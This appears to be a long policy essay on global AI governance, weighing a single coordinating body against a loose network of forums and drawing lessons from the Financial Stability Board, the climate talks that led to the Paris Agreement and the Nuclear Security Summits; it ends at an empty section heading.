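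An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions needs nine members, because nine states have nuclear weapons and an accident in any of them could start a war. The United States and China have made their statement, but it does not bind the other seven. The remaining UN members could add moral pressure, but they have no launch systems to put under human control.

Joint testing, like that of the AI safety institutes, also works best in a small group. The group can share the results much more widely, except for details that would help an attacker.

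As many countries as possible should adopt a shared definition of an AI incident. Wide membership could weaken the text because every country has to use the same definition, but a government gains little by using a definition that nobody else uses. Each additional country also sends in reports that the others would not have had. A small group could write the first version and invite everyone else to adopt it, with the most sensitive reports going only to governments that can keep them secret.

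Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks needs many members too. Criminals can take over badly protected computers in one country and use them to attack another, so the weakest participant may be a government with no AI industry. It will probably need money and technical help more than rules. The same is true of capacity-building in general, where countries can easily accept different duties because some pay and others receive help.

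These answers will change as the technology spreads. If training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough for thirty countries, a limit on such models will need all thirty to join, and the two governments that could have agreed on one earlier will have to persuade the other twenty-eight.

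## Would one coordinating body improve on a loose network of forums?

If a limit on advanced AI needs a few members and a definition of an AI incident needs as many as possible, governments will keep using several overlapping forums. A single coordinating body could manage the overlap, or the forums could manage it among themselves.

### How much do the forums overlap?

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic map of AI institutions in 2025, covering more than a hundred. According to the summary by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, no institution ranks above the others, many are in Europe, and they specialise so little that several do much the same work. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith mapped institutions from 2015 to 2024 and also found no central regulator.

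Scholars who compare regime complexes, which are groups of overlapping institutions, focus on rank and specialisation. An institution with authority over the others can settle conflicts between their rules. Specialisation prevents many conflicts, because a government that dislikes one institution's decision can't turn to another that does the same job. Either may be enough to keep order. In peacekeeping, the UN and thirteen regional organisations do similar work, but the regional organisations rely on the UN's resources and legal backing, which restrains disputes between them. AI institutions have little hierarchy or specialisation, so governments will probably find it easy to play them off against each other.

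Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied a smaller sample in June 2026. They coded 15 instruments and institutions by who may join, how formal they are and what they emphasise. An institution gets one point for formality for each of these: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. To measure emphasis, the researchers gave each principle in a founding text 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the principles into one score:

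orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act has the lowest possible score, −2, which means it gets full marks for rights and safety and none for the other three. The table shows eight of the 15 cases. Breadth ranges from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal membership).

| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formality (0–5) |
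|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | A club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | All states | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | All states | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
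| African Union AI strategy | States in the region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| WAICO, as proposed | All states | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Every body that screens members by shared values leans towards rights and safety. Only WAICO and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative have universal membership and lean strongly towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that AI governance is gaining a second centre.

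The formula exaggerates the gap somewhat. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. WAICO is only one point away from that even balance. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether other people would assign the same scores. They note that they took WAICO's aims from a founding statement but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

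The paper was drafted a month before governments signed the WAICO agreement. WAICO now has a treaty and a list of signatories, so it should score at least 2 for formality. One of the paper's predictions, that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, looks right so far.

There are many international AI institutions, but few countries take part in all the main initiatives. Only 6 of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). The same report cites a UN count in which 7 of the 193 member states had taken part in all seven major AI initiatives. A country that signed only three of the five declarations may have objected to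 the other two, or the hosts may not have invited it, so uneven participation doesn't necessarily indicate conflict.

Separate forums can arrive at similar priorities without a coordinator. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 documents from APEC (a group of Pacific economies), ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc), the African Union and the G20, and found the same ten themes in all four, including education, climate and gender equality. The forums use different tools, however. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures.

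However, some of the ten themes are as broad as "digital economy", which all four forums would be expected to mention. Anna Jobin and colleagues read 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that the guidelines appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant. Turobov and colleagues' own evidence includes an example of such disagreement, in which the African Union wants sovereignty over its data while APEC wants data to cross borders. Both positions may suit the economies concerned, but a company that operates in both regions still has to reconcile them.

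### What harm does overlap do?

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the result one wants. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of intellectual property in trade. Rich countries didn't want the UN's trade and development body to deal with it, so they pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful cases of forum shopping, so the freedom to choose a forum mainly helps governments that are already powerful.

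Forum shopping can also save a good proposal. Campaigners frustrated with slow disarmament talks moved to a new forum and secured the Ottawa treaty banning landmines. In AI, Canada and France proposed an international expert panel in 2018, and the United States blocked it in the G7 the next year. Its supporters moved the negotiations to the OECD, and in 2020 fifteen countries launched the Global Partnership on AI. Without a second forum, the proposal would probably have failed. But the partnership asked its members to share democratic values, which kept many countries out, and it made little progress towards agreement on meaningful rules, according to *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024).

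Companies can choose forums too. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms had joined an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council in September 2026, so that preference may have weakened.

A government that can't get its way in any existing forum can build a new one, which the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call competitive regime creation. China launched its 2023 initiative in parallel with the Bletchley summit. Natorski reports that about 40 states, mostly from the Global South, took part in its workshops, though China did not publish the full list. Guey and colleagues also see WAICO this way, as an organisation for states that felt like guests in the existing system.

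It is harder to show that these rival bodies have done damage. China still attended Bletchley and signed its declaration, and Chinese officials still describe the UN as the main venue for global rules. The damage would be more obvious if a sponsor forced other governments to choose, as US officials proposed in their draft letter on Pax Silica. A powerful central body wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If the only place to take a complaint refuses to act, a dissatisfied government has more reason to found a rival.

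Repeated reporting is a more mundane problem. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a closed dialogue on AI cooperation in April 2026 complained about having to reconcile requirements that differed in terms, definitions and scope. Some said this took effort away from improving safety practices and fell hardest on small organisations and public bodies. A hospital that uses AI may have one person handling everything, while a large developer can assign a team to translate one questionnaire into the terms of another. The evidence consists of anonymous remarks with no figures, but it fits experience with environmental agreements. There are hundreds of these, with their own meetings, monitoring and reports, and lawyers call the result "treaty congestion".

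Small delegations face the same pressure. Roberts and colleagues note that by March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the governments that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on its implementation tools. This may be partly because ministries were overstretched, but the recommendation was also not binding, so even a well-staffed ministry could ignore it.

*The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects of overlap depend on why actors turn it into open conflict. For AI, it matters whether an inconsistency is accidental or deliberate. If two agencies define an AI incident differently because they never compared drafts, they may need little more than a meeting to resolve it. But a government that keeps its definition narrow to limit what it must report needs an incentive to change, which a coordinator cannot provide just by aligning schedules.

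### The case for a central institution, and the case against

Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree that depends on how far a single institution is responsible for coordinating, overseeing or regulating an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental agreements are spread across many bodies.

Refrigerants are a good example of what can go wrong without a central authority. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they do not harm the ozone layer, but they are also potent greenhouse gases, which climate negotiators needed to curb. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on a remedy. A body with authority over both agreements might have acted sooner.

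The WTO shows how much influence a central institution can have. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided even discussing trade measures that might have been useful, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. People who want strong AI rules might find that influence attractive, but a central AI body focused on economic growth could discourage safety rules in the same way.

Cihon and colleagues also expect a central body to save resources. It could use one team of machine learning experts, while separate forums would each have to hire their own, and small countries and civil society groups would have fewer meetings to attend.

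However, a central body can take a long time to agree on anything. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in 8 months. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 with 125 parties, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The comparison is a little unfair because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property, but governments would probably add extra subjects to a central AI institution's agenda too.

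A central institution may fail to adapt. Cihon and colleagues point to the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules and who took part. They also worry that companies or powerful states could capture a central institution, using it for their own purposes, because lobbyists would have only one place to go. A network doesn't fully solve this, because a rich company can send people to every forum while its critics can afford to attend only two or three.

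Failure would also do more damage with one institution, and Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central institution "a fate worse than fragmentation". Governments can still use the summits or the UN if the Hiroshima process fails, but a failed flagship AI organisation could discredit later and better proposals, or survive as an ineffective body that blocks them.

A 2020 paper left open whether one coordinating body would be better than a loose network of forums. It proposed that governments watch whether the forums' rules conflict, whether the forums take steps to work together, and whether anyone fills the gaps. By these tests, the forums of 2026 have a mixed record. Their rules rarely conflict directly, and the G7 and the OECD work closely together. The gaps are more worrying, since no government has a duty to pass a warning from the US-Chinese incident channel to a third country.

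The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, recently argued for stronger central coordination. Its report, whose leaders included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge, proposes a UN-centred system that would review whether countries keep their commitments, monitor risks, mediate disputes and help countries recognise each other's standards. The organisation argues that a regulatory gap in one country can endanger all the others. This is a good reason to cover every country, but a weaker one for giving all four jobs to one institution, because a dispute panel and a team that monitors advanced models need different staff and different kinds of trust.

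### Several institutions, linked or left alone

Calls for a single AI authority were popular in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for one institution had faded. They list four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. Governments need progress on all four at once, and the right members differ for each job. Several institutions can also start work through non-binding agreements, without waiting for a treaty.

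Klein and Patrick acknowledge that without an authoritative institution "or even high-level conductor", the forums may duplicate work and leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. They also expect countries, especially the United States and China, to do more forum shopping and set up more rival bodies. As a remedy, they want countries to negotiate shared principles from the outset.

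Principles alone will not do much if Roberts and colleagues are right about how governments use them. All G20 members support fairness in AI, but the EU and China can both endorse the same text without changing anything they do. In the EU, fairness has meant restrictions on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

Roberts and colleagues call the existing arrangement a "weak regime complex", in which institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They think some of this separation is harmless. For example, UN diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons have little to gain from consulting a committee that writes risk management standards for businesses. But when several bodies separately write general principles for the same technology, they produce competing versions. Roberts and colleagues would therefore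 strengthen existing institutions and the links between them. They doubt that ambitious new institutions are realistic while states treat AI as a source of competitive advantage.

This is a sensible answer to the accidental inconsistencies. It does less to reduce competition between states, which Roberts and colleagues themselves identify as a main barrier. A better-funded OECD would still not include China.

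Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend the present arrangement and reject the idea of an "international traffic cop". They argue that if one forum becomes deadlocked, governments can work through another, just as internet data can take another route when a cable fails. They add that duplication lets governments compare several approaches and keep those that work.

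Recent events fit fairly well with the argument that deadlock in one forum need not stop the others. The UN Dialogue could go ahead in July 2026 although the G7 leaders had ignored the Hiroshima process in June. It is harder to find examples of forums experimenting with different approaches. Learning from such experiments requires somebody to collect comparable results, and forums that define an incident differently will not produce them without a deliberate effort.

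The internet also depends on more coordination than the comparison suggests. Data can take any of thousands of routes because the machines along the way follow the same protocols. A single organisation, ICANN, coordinates the names and numbers that identify each destination, but does not decide what people may publish. Kerry and colleagues rightly describe ICANN as proof that self-organised governance can last, but it is also a central coordinator with a narrow job. They also caution that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards. Adding protections afterwards would be risky with dangerous AI models.

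Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of the number of its connection points. The work of maintaining the connections grows in much the same way, because n forums have n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Seven forums make 21 pairs, and a hundred institutions make 4,950. If each dealt only with one central office, there would be 7 and 100 connections to maintain.

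A central office would reduce the number of links needed, but by less than the figures above, because many pairs of forums, such as the weapons diplomats and the business standards committee, never need to talk. Unlike direct links, it would also create the risk of every forum losing its connection to the others at once, if the office lost its funding or the trust of a major power. Forums that deal with each other often, as the G7 and the OECD do, would be wise to keep a direct link even with a central office.

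### Linking rules with "anchors and hooks"

Institutions can also link their rules without changing who belongs to which forum. "Decoding AI Governance", a 2026 draft report discussed at the April dialogue, describes one method, which uses anchors and hooks. An anchor is an instrument that others build on, and a hook connects another instrument to it. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework can be an anchor for other rules on finding and managing risks. It can also hook into the EU AI Act if a company uses the same information to meet the Act's transparency duties.

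Suppose a developer in Singapore already follows the national framework. Officials could publish a table matching each requirement with its equivalent in the G7 code, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The developer would see that its work already met most of the other three documents' requirements and that it had only a few items to add. Nobody would need to merge the four documents or agree on which was best.

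The method works where requirements differ in wording but are much the same in substance. Participants in the dialogue thought most of the divergence was in wording. Where governments want different things, a table can show the disagreement but can't remove it. The participants similarly said that computer systems can be interoperable, meaning that they exchange and use the same information, but that the more accurate goal for laws is compatibility, so that different rules can coexist.

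They also warned against "anchor inflation", in which every organisation calls its own document an anchor and users again face a long list with no guide to it. They thought the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor. But China does not belong to the OECD, and a Chinese official might be unwilling to build on its texts for that reason alone.

The tables also need constant updating. The same draft report sorts AI policy instruments into layers, from broad principles down to technical controls, and counts 8 layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. Participants asked for live maps because the field can change within a week. Some suggested combining existing OECD databases, which already cover policies in more than 80 countries. So even this decentralised method needs a staffed office to keep the maps current. Several of the people who promote it also wrote *Network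 architecture for global AI policy*, so they were not trying to introduce a central regulator.

### Orchestration, a middle course

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl developed a theory of how an institution can steer others without authority to command them. They call it orchestration. An orchestrator works through an intermediary to influence a target, which may be a government or a company. The intermediary takes part voluntarily. The theory separates orchestration from three other ways to govern:

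| | Acts directly on the target | Acts through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| With binding authority | Hierarchy | Delegation |
| Without binding authority | Collaboration | Orchestration |

An orchestrator can bring potential partners together, help set their agenda, give them money or expertise, and endorse their work so that others take it seriously. The UN Environment Programme, for example, wanted companies to report on their environmental performance but could not order them to, so it helped build up the Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit scheme with voluntary standards.

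The Hiroshima process works similarly, with the G7 as orchestrator, the OECD as intermediary and AI developers as targets. It also has the usual weakness of orchestration, since developers can decline to take part.

The OECD was an unusually willing intermediary because all the G7 countries belong to it and it already worked on AI. An orchestrator would find it harder to link every forum. Pax Silica's American leaders and WAICO's Chinese hosts would need to see some benefit in making their organisations consistent, though each may value its own partly as an alternative to the other's. The orchestrator also would not yet know whom to approach about the US-Chinese incident channel.

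A coordinating body would also need governments to trust it as a convener. If either China or the United States believed that the body served the other, it would see an invitation to compare incident definitions as an attempt to collect information. Governments would probably trust the body more easily if it had a modest task and open working papers. But it would also need something to offer, such as translation, technical staff or travel money for poorer delegations, because with only a mandate it would have to rely on the goodwill of busy people.

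Orchestration also raises a question of accountability. A secretariat that decides whose work to endorse, or which definition to put in front of a meeting, can shape the outcome without a vote by any government. Voluntary participation limits the damage because a forum can leave, but a small country with few alternatives may not feel free to do so. The secretariat would be more accountable if it published its reasons for each endorsement.

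### Does coordination need a single coordinator?

Most people in this debate want more coordination. Klein and Patrick regret the lack of a coordinator, Roberts and colleagues want stronger links, and even defenders of the loose network want shared terms and maps. Their arguments support a single coordinator much more strongly for some tasks than for others.

A single coordinator makes most sense for tasks where having two would defeat the purpose. If the OECD and the UN each kept its own numbered register of AI incidents, a researcher might count the same cyberattack twice. A common register, or at least a common numbering system, would prevent this. Similarly, a calendar of meetings helps a small ministry only if it includes all the main forums. Neither task involves judging anyone's policy, so governments have less reason to fight over who does it.

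Risk assessment benefits from some duplication, but a coordinator could ask the separate bodies to use the same terms so that readers can tell real disagreements from differences in vocabulary. The United States and China may not want a coordinator present at their talks on the limits of advanced AI. The coordinator could receive a public summary afterwards, but it would probably lose access to the talks if it tried to supervise them.

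Governments might also end up with a coordinator for each bloc. Guey and colleagues think the evidence best supports a future in which developing countries use WAICO to agree on a common position and then take it to broader forums. The OECD already does some of this work for richer democracies. Small ministries could skip some meetings because their bloc would represent them, and a handful of offices could compare definitions more easily than a hundred institutions could. But countries with ties to both blocs, such as Kazakhstan, would face pressure to pick a side, and each office would have an interest in keeping its members loyal.

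Any coordinator also adds to the workload it is supposed to reduce, because it holds meetings, circulates drafts and asks for information. Suppose a ministry with two AI specialists fills in four questionnaires a year, and a new coordinator sends a fifth asking what it wrote in the other four. The ministry saves work only if the other forums agree to accept one answer in place of their own forms, which a coordinator without binding authority cannot require.

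## What do finance, climate and nuclear security show about coordinating several tracks?

As with AI, governments have discussed finance, climate and nuclear security in several overlapping forums. They created a permanent coordinator for finance, relied on the hosts of yearly conferences for climate talks, and held four summits on nuclear security before handing the work to existing bodies.

| Subject | Talks between two powers | Groups of selected countries | Forum open to nearly all | Who linked them |
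|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Supervisors who share responsibility for a large bank | G20; Basel Committee, which writes bank rules | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Financial Stability Board, since 2009 |
| Climate | United States and China | Major Economies Forum | UN climate convention | Conference hosts and the UN climate secretariat |
| Nuclear security | United States and Russia | Nuclear Suppliers Group; Nuclear Security Summits | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Summit hosts and national officials, 2010–2016 |

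### Finance: a coordinator without a treaty

Before the 2008 financial crisis, separate international bodies wrote the rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. But the crisis spread across these sectors. The insurer AIG, for example, nearly collapsed because it had guaranteed mortgage investments held by banks. In April 2009 the G20 leaders replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a small group that the G7 had set up ten years earlier, with a larger Financial Stability Board (FSB).

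The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was set up without a treaty. Its 2012 charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members decide everything by consensus. The FSB reviews the work of the bodies that set financial standards, looks for overlaps and gaps, and develops its own standards on subjects no other body covers. The standard-setters report to the FSB but keep their independence. This is close to the orchestration described earlier, although FSB members also promise to apply international standards and to let other members review how well they do so.

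The FSB is small, with up to 40 staff in Basel and direct costs of 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, paid almost all of these costs and provided the offices free. The funding agreement runs for five years at a time, so the FSB, unlike the UN Dialogue, doesn't have to appeal for donations before each meeting.

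Its members are 70 institutions, most of them finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions. The United States has seats for the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many of the people who agree on a standard in Basel can therefore start writing it into national rules themselves, whereas a foreign ministry would have to persuade another institution to do so.

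One reform the FSB carried through deals with banks that are too big to fail. In 2008 governments rescued such banks with public money because a collapse would have damaged the whole economy. Since 2011 the FSB and the Basel Committee have published a yearly list of 29 or 30 globally important banks. A standard the FSB issued in 2015 requires each of them to fund itself partly with shares and long-term debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails. The minimum has been 18% of risk-weighted assets since 2022. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets therefore needs at least $180 billion from investors who would lose money before taxpayers did.

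Except for Brazil, every member jurisdiction that is home to one of these banks, or hosts an important part of one, has issued the requirement. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) estimated that all the banks subject to the final minimum met it in 2022. Both findings come from the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), which Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led at the G20's request.

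A year later Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, failed. The Swiss authorities had a plan for making its investors absorb the losses, but instead they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public money. In its own study of the episode, the FSB still concluded that its framework was credible and that the extra loss-absorbing funds had helped. The funds may have helped, but no government has yet put a bank of this size through the full procedure, so nobody knows whether one would be willing to.

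The 2008 crisis could explain much of this success. Governments had just spent enormous sums on rescues, and their voters were furious. Quarles found that members had carried out the recommendations agreed soon after the crisis more fully than later ones. The Basel Committee completed its main package of bank rules, Basel III, in 2017, and members were supposed to apply the last part by January 2023. By October 2025 the United States had not finalised its rules and Britain planned to start in 2027. From first draft to full use, Basel III will have taken nearly twenty years. The FSB had the same staff and peer reviews throughout, so these can't have been enough on their own to get members to carry out what they had agreed.

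#### How the peer reviews work

A Financial Stability Board country review examines one member, while a thematic review compares all members on one subject. According to the Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, peer reviews are an obligation of membership, so members cannot refuse to take part. The only sanction is a published report that other finance officials will read.

The reviews can also come late. By 2018, the IMF and the World Bank had identified weaknesses in how several members would fund a failing bank while winding it up. Quarles noted in 2025 that the FSB had still not comprehensively monitored these funding arrangements. The FSB published a peer review of public backstop funding on 9 October 2026, three days before Bailey's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026).

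Much of the other monitoring depends on members' own reports. National authorities fill in a questionnaire on whether they could safely wind up each large bank. Quarles found that the answers varied so much in detail and quality that banks and countries were difficult to compare. The FSB does not publish the results.

#### A shared code for companies

The FSB's work on a common identifier may be more relevant to AI than its bank rules. During the crisis, regulators struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. In 2011 the G20 asked the FSB to help create the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company in any country. By July 2025 there were 2.8 million active codes.

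The code is widely used in derivatives and securities markets. Companies elsewhere have been slower to adopt it because it costs money and they see little benefit. AI developers could be just as indifferent to a common numbering system for incidents. An office can design the system in a year or two, but developers will need a reason to use it, such as a regulator that rejects reports without a number.

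#### Too few members, or too little force?

Critics question the FSB's right to set standards for so many countries. South Africa is its only African member. The FSB runs six regional groups that reach another 70 jurisdictions, and non-members can use them to comment on planned standards and warn of risks in their markets. But non-members have no part in the decision, and the charter also tasks the groups with promoting the FSB's policies in each region. Non-members could fairly suspect that promotion matters more than consultation. The FSB also answers mainly to the G20, where most of these countries have no seat either.

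The usual defence is that the largest financial centres caused the crisis and have to fix their own banks first. This argument is convincing for rules for the 30 biggest banks, but less so for rules that a small country adopts because foreign investors expect it to.

Others think the FSB is too weak. In *A Medium Term 5–10 Year Vision for the Financial Stability Board*, Scott (2023) argued that the FSB should regularly check members' regulations for differences that threaten stability, and questioned whether its organisation, governance and funding were adequate. The two criticisms are hard to address together, because a larger membership would slow consensus, while stricter checks would make it more important who had agreed to them.

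Russia is still formally a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but its authorities have agreed not to attend meetings for now. The FSB carried on without much difficulty, probably because few of the world's largest financial risks originate in Russian banks.

### Climate: from Copenhagen to Paris

The UN climate convention of 1992 includes almost every country, and its members decide by consensus. Their first agreement with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, as Cihon and colleagues note. It set targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it.

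The United States worked through smaller groups instead. It led the Asia-Pacific Partnership, which obtained voluntary commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. In 2009 President Barack Obama launched the Major Economies Forum, whose 17 members included China, India and the EU and produced most of the world's emissions. Its leaders met in Italy that July and recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C. They could not adopt this as a UN goal, but their statement helped prepare for one.

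The UN conference in Copenhagen that December was supposed to produce a successor to Kyoto. Officials arrived with long drafts full of unresolved passages. A leaked Danish draft had already made developing countries suspect that the host was preparing a deal without them. On the last day, the leaders of about thirty countries wrote a short text of their own, and Obama settled the final points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. He announced the deal to journalists before most delegations had read it.

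During the night session that followed, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and others objected. Some thought the text too weak to protect them, and some rejected the process, in which a few leaders had written it. Without consensus, the conference could only "take note of" the Copenhagen Accord, so the accord had no formal standing.

The Copenhagen Accord contained the 2°C goal, a system of national pledges, and a promise from rich countries to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with it. After long consultations by Mexico, the next year's conference turned the accord's main points into formal UN decisions, with only Bolivia objecting. The substance had changed little, so the procedure at Copenhagen must have caused a good part of the trouble.

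#### The sequence that led to Paris

In 2011 all the members of the UN climate convention agreed to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would apply to every country. Two years later they invited each government to prepare its own pledge in advance. So when the United States and China made their joint announcement in Beijing in November 2014, the UN process already had a way to include it.

The United States said it would cut emissions by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. They also agreed on wording to address a long dispute about how much more rich countries should do than poor ones. They kept the old UN phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances". Negotiators put the addition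 into a UN decision the next month and then into the Paris Agreement.

Other governments had a year to respond, and more than 180 countries submitted pledges before the Paris conference ended. The UN climate secretariat published the pledges and calculated their combined effect. France, the host, invited leaders to the opening of the conference instead of the end, so that they could give political support and then leave the text to negotiators. The conference adopted the agreement by consensus on 12 December 2015. The United States and China joined at the same time, which helped the agreement enter into force within eleven months.

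The timing clearly helped, but the content of the bilateral deal may have helped more. At Copenhagen, a small group wrote a text for everybody. In 2014, two governments announced what they would do and left the others to decide their own contributions. Another government's promise to cut emissions is much harder to object to than a text others have written for you.

#### Other reasons for the success, and its limits

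Several other things had changed since 2009. Solar power had become far cheaper, and severe air pollution gave China its own reasons to burn less coal. The French hosts could learn from the Danish hosts' mistakes. Any of these might have produced an agreement even with a worse sequence.

The Paris Agreement also required less than many governments had wanted. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators weakened it so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. It obliges governments to submit pledges but not to meet their targets. In the last hours of the talks, the United States objected to wording that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and the organisers changed the word to "should". But the Copenhagen Accord had also relied on voluntary pledges, so low demands cannot fully explain the outcome in Paris.

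The pledges fall well short of the agreement's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming this century would reach 2.3–2.5°C if governments carried out all their pledges, and about 2.8°C under existing policies. At the time of the Paris conference, comparable projections were 3–3.5°C. Some of the improvement comes from cheaper technology that countries would have bought anyway. The United States has also left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, without a penalty.

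The sequence therefore produced nearly universal participation and pledges that outsiders can add up, but governments promised too little and the largest historical emitter left.

### Nuclear security: summits that handed over their work

Nuclear diplomacy has had all three tracks for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated limits on their own weapons. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 on-site inspections a year. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

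The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a coalition of 48 exporting countries. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The IAEA, with about 180 member states, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA work together simply and effectively without a coordinating office. Under the group's guidelines, a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state must normally accept IAEA inspections at all its nuclear sites before a member will sell it a reactor or fuel. The suppliers need no inspectors of their own, and the IAEA gains access it could not have obtained by persuasion. The weakness is that the group can make exceptions to its own rule, as it did for India in 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

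None of these arrangements dealt adequately with theft. IAEA inspectors check whether a government has misused its uranium, but the government itself is responsible for guarding it. Terrorists who stole enough uranium might build a crude bomb. Obama called the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010 to draw leaders' attention to this gap, and 47 countries took part. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

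Senior officials, known as sherpas, prepared each nuclear security summit over many months and kept in touch between summits. They still had to negotiate communiqués that every country could accept, so the texts were cautious. But leaders could also bring a national pledge, called a "house gift", or join a group pledge, called a "gift basket", and no single country could block either. In one 2014 gift basket, 35 countries promised to apply the IAEA's security guidance at home, although Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign at the time.

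#### What did the summits change?

Obama told the final summit that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium shortly before the Seoul meeting. An amendment strengthening the treaty on protecting nuclear material, which had lacked enough ratifications since 2005, entered into force five weeks after the final summit.

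The summits did not cause all of this. The United States had run a programme to remove such material since 2004, with Russian help, and it paid for many of the shipments. Some of the countries that announced removals at a summit would have made them anyway. But a leader about to meet fifty others wants something to announce, and officials could use the summit date to get a slow ministry to act sooner. The summits had much less effect on military stocks, which make up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material.

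#### Russia's absence and the handover

Russia told the other participants in late 2014 that it would not join the preparations for the 2016 summit. Its relations with the West had collapsed after it annexed Crimea that year, which is probably reason enough. But it also complained that the host had special rights in the preparations, and that a limited group of countries was trying to direct international organisations that had many other members. The second complaint resembles the objection to the small group at Copenhagen. Russia has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, so any plan for securing the material worldwide was incomplete without it.

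At the last summit, in 2016, participants approved action plans for five existing bodies: the UN, the IAEA, the police organisation Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and a G7-led partnership that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. Because the summit had no authority over these bodies, participants could only promise to support the plans as members of each one.

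Some of the follow-up continued. About forty governments formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials meet alongside the IAEA's annual conference. The IAEA held ministerial meetings on nuclear security in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and parties to the amended treaty reviewed it in 2022. But the Global Initiative, which the United States and Russia co-chaired, suspended its work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

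The handover did not preserve the pressure on leaders, and an official who attends a contact group cannot order a defence ministry to give up its uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that had supported the summits, publishes an index of how well countries protect nuclear material. It found in 2020 that progress had slowed, and in 2023 that conditions had worsened in many countries. The war and rising political tension may be more to blame than the end of the summits.

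### What can three cases support?

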